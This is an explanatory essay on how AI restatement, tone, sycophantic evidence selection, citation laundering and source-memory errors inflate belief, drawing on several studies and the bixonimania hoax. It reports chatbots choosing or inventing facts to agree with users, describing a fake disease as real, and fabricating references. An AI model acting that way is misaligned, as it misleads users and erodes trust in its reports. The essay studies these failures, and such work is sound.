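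| What the assistant does | Repeats the claim if true | Repeats the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the engineer | Equally often | Equally often | 1 | 70% |
| Checks a little | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 73% |
| Gives its own view, as the manager wrongly assumes | 90% | 10% | 9 | 95% |
| Looks for a work order and finds one | 95% | 5% | 19 | 98% |

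The manager's 90% could be an accurate summary of the assistant's past reports. If engineers at the plant are usually right, an assistant that copies them will usually be right too, even if it never catches a mistake. To judge how strongly its agreement supports a claim, the manager would need to know how often the assistant repeats a claim when the claim is false.

The second row describes an assistant that compares remarks with the maintenance schedule and leaves out some that do not fit. When it includes a remark, the probability that the remark is true rises by only three percentage points. An omission would be much more informative, because the assistant leaves out 20% of false claims and only 5% of true ones. A manager who knew that the assistant had left out the engineer's remark should lower the probability from 70% to about 37%. But few readers of a finished report would notice a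 missing sentence, so most of the value of a weak check is easily lost.

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement between dependent sources can ever count as extra evidence. Alvin Goldman criticizes the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, which Coady calls the non-independence principle. The odds form suggests that a copier could add evidence by choosing whom to copy. If the assistant passed on remarks only from engineers with good records, a stranger would learn something about this engineer from its repetition, but the manager would learn nothing because the manager already knows who made the remark and how reliable that person is.

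### One source heard several times

People make this error even when they can see the copying. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group of 80 read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

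Compared with people who read one article on each side, agreement was 15 points higher among those who read four articles citing four different experts, and 13 points higher among those who read four articles citing the same expert. The groups were too small to rule out a true difference of a few points, but one expert cited four times clearly had most of the effect of four experts. Inattention does not explain the result, because participants were good at picking out the experts' names from a list, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every name correctly.

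The participants' ratings might have been reasonable, since four journalists who relied on the same expert might each have checked that the expert was reliable. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a proposed Swedish tax policy. Students could not have verified the economics, and every supporting essay used the same six facts. Agreement still rose by 11 points with one source and 12 with four. Asking people to identify the sources before giving their rating did not remove the effect either.

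In a further experiment, participants mistook repetition for independent confirmation immediately after stating that agreement among independent sources was more believable. They did discount repetition correctly when the information could be perceived directly, such as an event that someone witnessed. A manager might therefore do better to ask who saw the new valve than who agrees that it is new.

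Of the studies discussed here, the one by Yousif and colleagues comes closest to testing literal restatement, since its articles and essays gave the same information in slightly different words. But the supposed writers were journalists and students, so the experiments don't show whether readers give more or less credit to a restatement by an AI.

### Sources that share part of their information

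A person or AI repeating a claim often mixes what it heard with something of its own. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied whether people can separate the two. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group saw all four estimates unaltered. The other saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained this arrangement in detail, and participants were tested on it.

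An earlier version of the paper, by Enke and Zimmermann (2013), gives an example in which the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer is their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the hidden 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and the other two hidden estimates in the same way. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would answer 9.88, which is too high because A's estimate of 12 is part of all four.

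The researchers scored each answer from 0, the best answer, to 1, which meant the participant ignored the overlap completely. According to the Enke and Zimmermann appendix, the median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group, with 47 people in each. With tripled stakes, the median for overlapping reports was nearly the same (0.65), and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In another version, participants traded assets whose value depended on the answer and learned the correct value after every round. Their median score was 0.69.

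People varied widely around these medians. The researchers fitted a statistical model with two types of participant, in which about 17% were close to the best answer and the rest averaged 0.79.

More reports from the same origin make the problem worse. Suppose each of N − 1 intermediaries gives a weight of α to the shared estimate and the rest to its own. For a reader who ignores the overlap, the expected distortion is

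α × (N − 1) / N × (error in the shared estimate).

With four equally weighted reports, three eighths of the error in A's estimate enters the answer on top of A's legitimate influence. As the number of reports grows, this extra share approaches one half. A reader who collects more reports to be safe will therefore rely more heavily on the one source those reports share.

Nearly all participants corrected for a different distortion, in which each intermediary multiplied an estimate by 1.5. They also did far better with overlapping reports after a short written hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what this implied, which brought the median score down to 0.09. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic once they realized it was needed.

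A disclosure without such a prompt may achieve less. In the 2013 version, Enke and Zimmermann also asked people to predict German economic growth for 2012 from real newspaper articles. One article reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several institutes. Another reported one of those institutes' own forecast of 1.3%, which the joint forecast had already taken into account. People who read only about the joint forecast gave a median estimate of 0.82%, while those who read both articles gave 1.1%. The median was still 1.1% when people also read a summary pointing out that the institute had contributed to the joint forecast. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A dashboard label reading "Source: handover report" would likewise disclose the overlap without prompting the manager to think about it.

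These experiments test partial restatement, in which a report combines old information with new. They also used computers that followed a simple published rule, but with an AI, it is harder to work out how much of the report came from the engineer.

### Evidence selected to fit a belief

An AI can also make someone too confident without repeating anything, by supplying genuine evidence that it has selected to agree with them. Batista and Griffiths model this process in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot responds with an example, d₁, drawn from the examples one would expect if h* were true. The user wrongly assumes that the example is a fair sample of the world and updates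 by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses that users pick and the examples they receive, the result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The average belief does not move, although individuals can become more certain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 users each think there is a 70% chance that a claim is true. Seventy tell the chatbot that it is true and 30 that it is false, and 80% of the chatbot's examples support whatever the user said. Then 62 users receive an example supporting the claim and rise to about 90%, while 38 receive one against it and fall to about 37%. The average is still 70%. The examples favour each side exactly as often as the users expected, so they don't look suspicious, but they carry no information about the world.

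As the conversation continues, each user becomes more certain of one hypothesis, which may be the wrong one. The result about the average depends on users picking hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 had told the chatbot the hypothesis they considered most likely, as people often do, the average would have risen to about 80%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an AI agent running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The five conditions differed in the agent's instructions.

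| Condition | How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2" | 8.4% |
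| Default | No instruction beyond running the task | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default agent, and their confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale between the first round and the last. Confidence fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and rose by 9.5 in the confirming condition. It also rose by 5.4 points with the default agent, even though the rules those people settled on were nearly always wrong.

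Several of the planned comparisons were inconclusive. Confirming sequences did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones (p = 0.143). The default and confirming agents did not differ significantly in discoveries (p = 0.686) or confidence (p = 0.159), and in further tests they were equivalent within fairly wide limits. The default agent's disadvantage against the disconfirming one was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The comparison between the default agent and random sequences was exploratory, although the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The random condition also lost the most participants before the final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition).

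Every sequence in the confirming, disconfirming and random conditions obeyed the true rule, so the experiment tests the effect of selective evidence and provides little evidence about restated claims. Someone who sees 8-10-12 after guessing "increases by 2" at least learns that 8-10-12 is allowed, but a manager learns nothing more about the valve by reading the same claim twice.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

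*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when such a conversation continues for 100 rounds. The paper uses *delusional spiraling* to mean long chatbot conversations that leave people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. The simulated user starts at 50% on some claim and states an opinion in each round, choosing it with a probability proportional to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and replies with a statement about one of them. In some rounds it picks a fact at random and reports it accurately. In the others it is sycophantic and gives the reply that best supports the user's opinion, making it up if necessary.

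A trusting user multiplies her odds on a view by 1.5 for every reply that favours it. Twelve more replies for the false view than against it therefore move her from 50% to over 99% confidence in it, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became almost certain of the false view.

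Forcing the chatbot to be truthful reduced the number of spirals, but 10% sycophancy still produced significantly more than no sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which fact to present. When a user states the false view, a randomly chosen fact supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot choosing between two facts has at least one that supports her 64% of the time, since both support the true view only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Most of the evidence she sees in those rounds is therefore true but misleading.

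Warning the user helped more. A warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is, while also judging the claim. Spirals became much rarer but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. They declined from 60% upward because the user can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees nearly all the time.

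With both measures together, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when sycophancy was 20% or more. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do.

No people took part in these simulations, so the results do not predict how often real users spiral. They do show that even someone who reasons well can spiral if the chatbot is their only source. The engineer, by contrast, can go and check the valve. Real people may also reason less well than the simulated user. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) ran experiments in which people had to allow for evidence they did not see. Some fully corrected for the missing evidence, but many answered as if it did not exist.

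The number puzzle and the simulation both concern evidence that an AI selects or invents. A restatement can mislead without such selection if the reader counts it as new evidence.

### How tone and detail affect belief

How much a reader believes an AI's statement also depends on how it is written. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each. The responses came in two levels of detail and three tones. Detailed responses had more citations, facts and statistics. The low-confidence tone used hedges such as "I'm not sure," the high-confidence tone used phrases such as "I can confidently say," and the medium tone used neither.

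The assistant wrote "The valve was replaced in May" in the medium tone, which was also the language model's usual style when the researchers did not request one. This tone was the most persuasive of the three. Compared with hedged responses, it moved beliefs 5.8 points further toward the AI's position and roughly doubled the odds that people would switch sides. Emphatic responses moved beliefs only 3.4 points further than hedged ones and did not make people significantly more likely to switch. Readers who watch for boastful language may therefore miss the tone that influences them most.

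Detailed responses moved beliefs 3.7 points further than brief ones and more than doubled the odds of a switch. Some of this was reasonable, since additional facts and citations can be evidence. The effect of tone is harder to justify because the researchers changed the tone but not the content. An assistant that deletes "I think" when rewriting text, as models often do, makes roughly the change that Wu and colleagues found persuasive.

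Tone had a stronger effect on people who were initially unsure. The manager is in that position, with no opinion about the valve before reading the report. However, the experiment did not test restatement, because the AI gave its own answers and comments instead of repeating what participants had told it.

### When an AI's agreement is evidence

Treating every AI statement as a repeated claim would also be a mistake. In the factual half of their experiment, Wu and colleagues used only verified AI answers, but did not tell participants that the answers were all correct. After reading them, participants judged 80.0% of claims correctly, up from 63.3%. People who dismissed the AI would have gained nothing, and those who still disagreed with it were wrong.

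The AI's agreement was informative there because its answer did not depend on the participant's guess and so could have contradicted a wrong one. An assistant at the plant could also provide independent evidence by searching the maintenance database for a work order before writing its report. In the last row of the table above, such an assistant repeats 95% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, so its report raises the probability of the valve claim from 70% to about 98%. A manager who had learned to ignore AI repetition would stay at 70% and might send someone to inspect a new valve.

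To tell whether the assistant checked the claim or copied it, the manager has to find out what the assistant consulted and whether it would have written something different if the records had contradicted the claim. Even a work order may not be independent confirmation. If the engineer filled it in from memory last week, the assistant has found an older copy of the same recollection, and the probability should stay close to 70%. The manager could learn this only from a record of where the work order came from.

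## How citation builds authority without evidence

Authors normally cite their sources, so published research contains a partial record of where claims came from. Readers can follow the citations back to check whether they lead to data, but few have time to do this. A claim with many citations looks well supported even when all of them lead back to a guess. Such citation laundering does not require dishonesty, since each author may simply trust the paper they cite.

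### Following a claim through its citations

Researchers study this process by building a citation network for a single claim. Each document that states the claim, or that another document cites for it, is a node. Each citation made in support of the claim is a directed edge, an arrow from the citing document to the cited one. The network leaves out citations made for other purposes, so a paper cited 500 times for its laboratory method but never for the claim would have no incoming arrows.

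Suppose the plant's policy is to inspect one model of valve every ten years, on the grounds that such valves last for twenty. Four documents bear on the twenty-year figure:

- The *policy* states the figure and cites an industry review and an engineering handbook.
- The *review* states the figure and cites the handbook and a manufacturer's leaflet.
- The *handbook* states the figure but gives no data and no source.
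- The *leaflet* describes the valve but gives no lifetime for it.

A *citation path* is a sequence of one or more arrows. This network has four citations but six paths. The path from the policy to the review stops partway because the review cites other documents. The table shows where the other five end.

| Path | Ending |
|---|---|
| Policy → handbook | Unsupported assertion |
| Review → handbook | Unsupported assertion |
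| Policy → review → handbook | Unsupported assertion |
| Review → leaflet | Dead end (the leaflet never made the claim) |
| Policy → review → leaflet | Dead end (the leaflet never made the claim) |

The policy cites two sources, and one of those cites two more, but none of the citation paths leads to data. If the handbook's author had run valves until they failed and published the results, three of the five paths would end in data, but all three would lead to the same test.

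Paths multiply much faster than citations. A new document adds one path for each citation it makes, plus one for every path that already starts from a document it cites. Two paths start from the review, so a newsletter that cited only the review would add three and bring the total from six to nine. A newsletter that cited only the handbook would add one. The number of paths measures how widely a claim has spread through citation, and a claim with many paths can have very little evidence behind it.

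### Beta amyloid in muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from research on Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed beta amyloid or its precursors in the disease. He then classified their 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

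Four of the papers with primary data supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data, so they provided less evidence than four independent studies would. Six other papers weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

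Of the 214 later citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so hostility to a rival laboratory does not explain the bias. In one of those two, the researchers found that immune cells invading the muscle also produced beta amyloid, in this disease and in other inflammatory muscle diseases. They never cited that finding afterward, although they cited other primary data papers about beta amyloid 104 times.

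This pattern may have innocent causes. Greenberg points out that researchers often have nothing more to write about something they failed to find, whereas a positive result leads to further papers. Authors who relied on review articles may also never have learned of the contrary evidence, because no review mentioned it.

The claim spread mainly through those reviews. Greenberg calls it *amplification* when a claim gains support through citations to papers that contain no data about it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths, although nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical data.

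Greenberg measured authority with a type of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages. The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim, but six of them contained no data on whether it was true in patients. He then simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers containing that evidence became authorities too. The claim's apparent standing therefore depended heavily on which papers authors chose to cite. Greenberg did not test the claim itself, so his results cannot settle whether it is true.

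### How citations change a claim

Bias and amplification can occur even if every author describes the cited papers accurately. Greenberg's third category, *invention*, covers citations that make a source appear to support a claim it does not support.

In *citation diversion*, an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. One research team found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

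*Citation transmutation* is the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Greenberg's example is a narrower claim, that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears in the muscle. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes." A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come before the damage, and cited the earlier paper as its source. Twenty-seven papers made the narrower claim with varying degrees of certainty, using 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that did not discuss the order of events. An AI that drops a hedge while rewriting a sentence changes the wording in the same way, but transmutation also attaches a reference, so the stronger version appears to have a source.

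Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, in 17 citations to 12 abstracts. This lets a claim enter the literature without anyone publishing the methods and data behind it.

Some of these distortions appeared in grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Greenberg requested 27 of these proposals from the agency and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. One proposal justified its focus on beta amyloid by stating that the build-up was an early event, citing two papers. The first paper had offered this as a hypothesis, and the second had called it likely, citing the first. The nine seemed to be the proposals most relevant to the claim, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in grant applications generally.

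### Two statistics about irrigation

Greenberg chose his claim because it mattered to patients, so it may not be typical. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied the method on a larger scale to two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of global freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that stated at least one of the figures or that others had cited as a source for them.

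Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures provided original data, though elsewhere the paper gives 1.5% as a share of only the documents where citation chains end. About 30% of the documents in each network were such endpoints, which made it look as though many researchers had arrived at the figures independently.

About 80% of citation paths for the 40% figure ended without empirical support. Half of those ended in documents that stated the figure without data or a source, and half in documents that did not contain it. For example, at least six documents directly cited a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy for the 40% figure, but the figure does not appear in that report. About 60% of paths for the 70% figure ended without support, split evenly between the same two kinds of document. Another 11% led to documents that the researchers could not obtain, some of which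 may contain data.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Puy and colleagues describe them as shares of citation paths, but the formula in their methods counts documents with at least one path to an unsupported ending. In the valve network, two of the five completed paths (40%) end at the leaflet, but two of the four documents (50%) have a path to it. The same two documents also have paths to the handbook, so adding the shares for the two endings would count them twice. The researchers also counted a citation only if the author had attached it to the sentence containing the claim, so an author who put the reference in the next sentence would have appeared to have no source.

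Citation changed the strength of the claim on roughly one path in six, weakening it almost as often as strengthening it. On 9% of paths, a citing author turned an uncertain version of the figure into a firm one, for example by writing "70%" where the source had "approximately 70%." On about 8%, an author did the reverse. Many of these changes were milder than Greenberg's example, since dropping "approximately" matters less than presenting a hypothesis as a finding.

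Some authors changed the content instead. A common error was to turn 70% of water *withdrawals* into 70% of water *consumption*, or the reverse. Much of the water that farmers withdraw can return to rivers and aquifers, but water that crops consume is no longer available to others nearby. A planner who confuses the two could conclude that a region has almost no water to spare when it has plenty.

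The researchers could not establish how either figure became popular. The earliest primary source they found for the 40% figure is a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, which projected that irrigation would need to supply 40% of grain, rather than of all crops, in the year 2000. Only one document in the network cites the book, so it probably did little to spread the figure. According to Puy and colleagues, another popular statistic, that Americans use 500 million plastic straws a day, came from an estimate by a nine-year-old and spurred bans by Starbucks and Marriott.

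A citation path that leads to data may still lead to poor data. For both figures, authors most often cited Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Since 1995, its figures on irrigated grain have covered only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas. Almost all the values are imputed, meaning that earlier or estimated numbers fill the gaps. In a citation network, Aquastat counts as original data just as a careful global survey would.

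Puy and colleagues also recalculated both figures from the available datasets and models. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize production ranged from 18% to 50%, and was below 40% in four fifths of their simulations. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, but the middle 95% of simulations fell between 70% and 85%. The popular 70% may therefore be roughly right, or somewhat too low, despite its poor sourcing. A citation network can show that authors had little reason to be confident in a number, but checking the number requires other evidence.

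### An invented disease

Networks like these are hard to trace to their origins because the claims are decades old. A Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided this difficulty by inventing a claim. In early 2024, the team began publishing material about *bixonimania*, a non-existent eyelid condition that it attributed to blue light from screens. Anyone who later described the condition as real must have relied on the team's material, directly or through others, so even a thousand websites describing it would amount to one source.

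The team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that have not been peer reviewed), and filled the preprints with clues that they were fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, reports that the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people, but also states that "this entire paper is made up." *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial on "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding it. It also gives the wavelength of "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

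The preprints also cite sources that make the disease look established. The reference list of *Bixonimania* includes papers dated 2023 with the disease in their titles, although the team only began circulating the name in 2024. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* cites one of the team's own web pages under the name of a research foundation and labels it a "Fictional Reference." The number of references might have reassured readers who did not check them and so did not discover that the disease was invented.

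Chatbots soon described bixonimania, the invented disease, as real. Nature's April 2026 article, the main account of the experiment, reported chatbot answers from April 2024, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of them. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition." Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, but others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Introducing the disease unprompted is a worse error than accepting a name the user supplied.

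The blog posts are a likelier source than the fake preprints for the answers chatbots gave in April, unless those answers came in the last few days of the month. The first post dates from March, while the machine-learning preprint appeared only in those last days and the blue-light preprint did not appear until May. Chatbots are usually said to have repeated the preprints, but describing a disease on the strength of a blog would be a more serious error in one respect.

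### How the disease reached a journal

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. They studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In their discussion, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cited the blue-light preprint.

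Whether this was a transmutation depends on which part of the preprint it is compared with. The abstract begins by calling the link a hypothesis, but the discussion claims to have demonstrated "a clear link." The second half of the Cureus sentence is easier to judge. It states that further research on the mechanism "is underway," whereas the preprint says only that such research "is warranted." No such research existed. Whoever wrote the sentence originated a false claim, and the citation made it appear to come from the preprint.

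The paper was about something else and mentioned the disease only in passing, and its measurements of the 250 patients did not depend on that remark. The irrigation figures spread the same way, since authors usually mention them in the first lines of an introduction to show that their subject matters. A reviewer concentrating on a study's methods and results could easily overlook such a sentence.

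Smithsonian magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That is plausible, because the jokes in the full text are hard to miss. The abstract contains fewer clues, though it refers to Fitzpatrick skin types "Q and Z," and a dermatologist would know that the scale has six types, numbered I to VI. The scientists may have skimmed the abstract, seen only the title, or taken the sentence and its reference from somewhere else.

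The evidence does not establish that a chatbot supplied the citation, which would complete a loop from fake preprint to AI to medical journal. The Cureus paper does not explain how the reference was found. The reference has the correct title and a full web address, and it lists the same three authors as the preprint server does, although the preprint's own text credits a fourth contributor. Whoever compiled it evidently had the server's listing or something copied from it. The same entry could have come from a person using a search engine, from a reference manager, or from a chatbot with web access.

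The citation network would look the same in all these cases, with one arrow from the Cureus paper to the preprint. Authors cite the document they want to rely on, which may not be where they encountered the claim. People have long copied references from reviews they did not cite, which also leaves a gap in the network. Gaps left by chatbots are harder to fill, because a review remains in the library, while a chatbot's answer usually exists only in one person's conversation history.

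### References to papers that do not exist

The bixonimania preprint was fraudulent, but it existed, so anyone who followed the citation could read the jokes in it. AI systems can also cite papers that nobody wrote. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same researchers, who flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published biomedical papers. These typically had plausible titles that matched no real paper, and identifiers that led to unrelated papers. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

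A researcher building a citation network would struggle to classify a fabricated reference. It resembles a dead end, since it leads to no document that makes the claim. It also resembles the 11% of paths in the irrigation study that led to documents the researchers could not obtain. Someone who fails to find an old government report cannot easily tell whether the library lacks it or it never existed. The more fabricated references there are, the less a researcher can assume that an unavailable source might contain data.

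The audit has the same limitation as the bixonimania case. Published papers do not show which model produced a fabricated reference, how often that model does so, or whether it invented the reference outright or garbled the details of a real paper. The audit cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If that is right, AI probably had some part in most biomedical papers from that period, but this is weak evidence that it supplied any particular reference. To learn more about the models, the researchers asked 26 of them to provide references for passages of biomedical text and checked the results.

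### Corrections after publication

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and about a week before Nature's report. On 10 April, the preprint server withdrew the blue-light preprint, listed under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content." The preprint had been online for almost two years. After Nature's report, several AI systems began giving corrected answers about the disease.

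A correction can spread the way the claim did, from a document to the papers that cite it. An editor who learns that the preprint is fake can search for papers that cite it and find the one in Cureus. That search would miss an article whose author learned about bixonimania from a chatbot and mentioned it without a reference. The correction also wouldn't reach people who heard from a chatbot that they might have the disease, unless they asked again.

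## What people and transcripts can recover about who had an idea

The Cureus paper does not explain how its authors came to cite a fake preprint. To find out, an investigator could ask the authors or read any conversations they had with a chatbot. To learn who first mentioned May, a colleague at the plant can likewise ask the engineer or open the assistant's chat log.

### Memory for the source of an idea

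Psychologists distinguish between remembering that one encountered an idea or statement (*item memory*) and remembering where it came from (*source memory*). According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, people infer a memory's source from its features. Someone who remembers struggling to think of an idea will usually conclude that it was theirs, while someone who remembers where it appeared on a screen will conclude that they read it. When such details are faint, people rely on weaker cues, such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. An AI's suggestions are easy to mistake for one's own thoughts because they fit the task at hand, read fluently and often go straight into the document.

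In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested 184 people's source memory after AI use. Participants thought of five ideas, each a few keywords long, for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half the problems and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for the rest. They then wrote one sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time. When they used it, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognized, they reported whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

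| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The raw totals across all four conditions were 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences. The total for sentences is lower than every estimate in the last column, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

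Zindulka and colleagues also report these results as odds. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly identifying who had the idea were 95% lower when the AI had the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. These figures are easy to misread as drops in accuracy. In the second case, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, from 92.4% (odds of about 12 to 1) to 64.0% (about 1.8 to 1), which is an 86% reduction in odds.

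The 37.7% is below the 50% that guessing would have produced. When participants had written the sentence themselves, they claimed about 62% of the AI-assisted ideas as their own. Assuming that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would produce this pattern. That assumption fails only when one party had the idea and the other wrote the sentence. Participants had reason to rely on it, since the test showed them the sentences but not the original keywords, and 58% mentioned writing style as a clue. Zindulka and colleagues add that an idea leaves fewer visual details in memory than a sentence does, and that developing an idea may make it feel like one's own.

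A second statistical model, which separated remembering from guessing, estimated that people who recognized an item remembered who had the idea 39% of the time and who wrote the sentence 62% of the time. When they guessed, they credited themselves with the idea 57% of the time and the AI with the sentence 60% of the time.

The valve report resembles the third row of the table, because the engineer supplied the claim and the assistant wrote the sentence. People in that position credited AI with over a third of the ideas they'd had alone. The engineer might remember the source more accurately, since a memory of a real valve has more detail than a quick suggestion about ocean plastic. But the engineer could still sincerely tell a colleague that "May" came from the assistant.

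The colleague could not rely on how sure the engineer sounded. In both kinds of mixed work, participants rated their confidence about the idea's source at around 80 out of 100, five points lower than for work done entirely alone. They were less than two points more confident when right than when wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. They also overestimated their overall accuracy by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, but that fairly modest error is less serious than the lack of any useful link between confidence and accuracy in mixed work. Participants claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen, so a person who describes how an idea arose may have had nothing to do with it.

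The experiment measured whether people remembered using AI, which is slightly different from remembering who originated an idea. For example, a participant might have typed "What about floating barriers?" and pasted the chatbot's tidier version into the form. The experiment would have counted that idea as made with AI, and only the conversation could show that it came from the participant.

### Tracing contributions through a transcript

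Reading a long conversation to find out who contributed what is slow work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, automate it with a system called CoTrace. It treats a conversation as an attempt to produce some *outcome*, such as a travel plan, that must meet certain *requirements*. A requirement is the smallest condition that a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "includes a rest stop after lunch." CoTrace works in four stages:

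1. A language model splits each message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It links each action to an outcome and labels it as *shaping* the goal, *executing* it or neither.
2. The model extracts the requirements for each outcome. It records which action created each one, along with any later revision or deletion.
3. For each requirement, the software finds earlier turns with a similar meaning, and the model judges whether the actions in them influenced it. An action that deals with the requirement directly scores 4 or 5, and one that only provided helpful context scores 1 to 3. The model also scores later actions that carry the requirement out.
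4. The software adds up the scores for each party in each role.

If I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, the contribution of party p in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = the sum of I(a → r) over all actions a that p took in role ρ.

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to schedule next month's valve inspections. The assistant drafts a schedule and asks whether any valves need scaffolding. The engineer replies that all valves that need it must be inspected in the same week, and the assistant revises the schedule to meet this requirement. The scores below are invented.

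| Action | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
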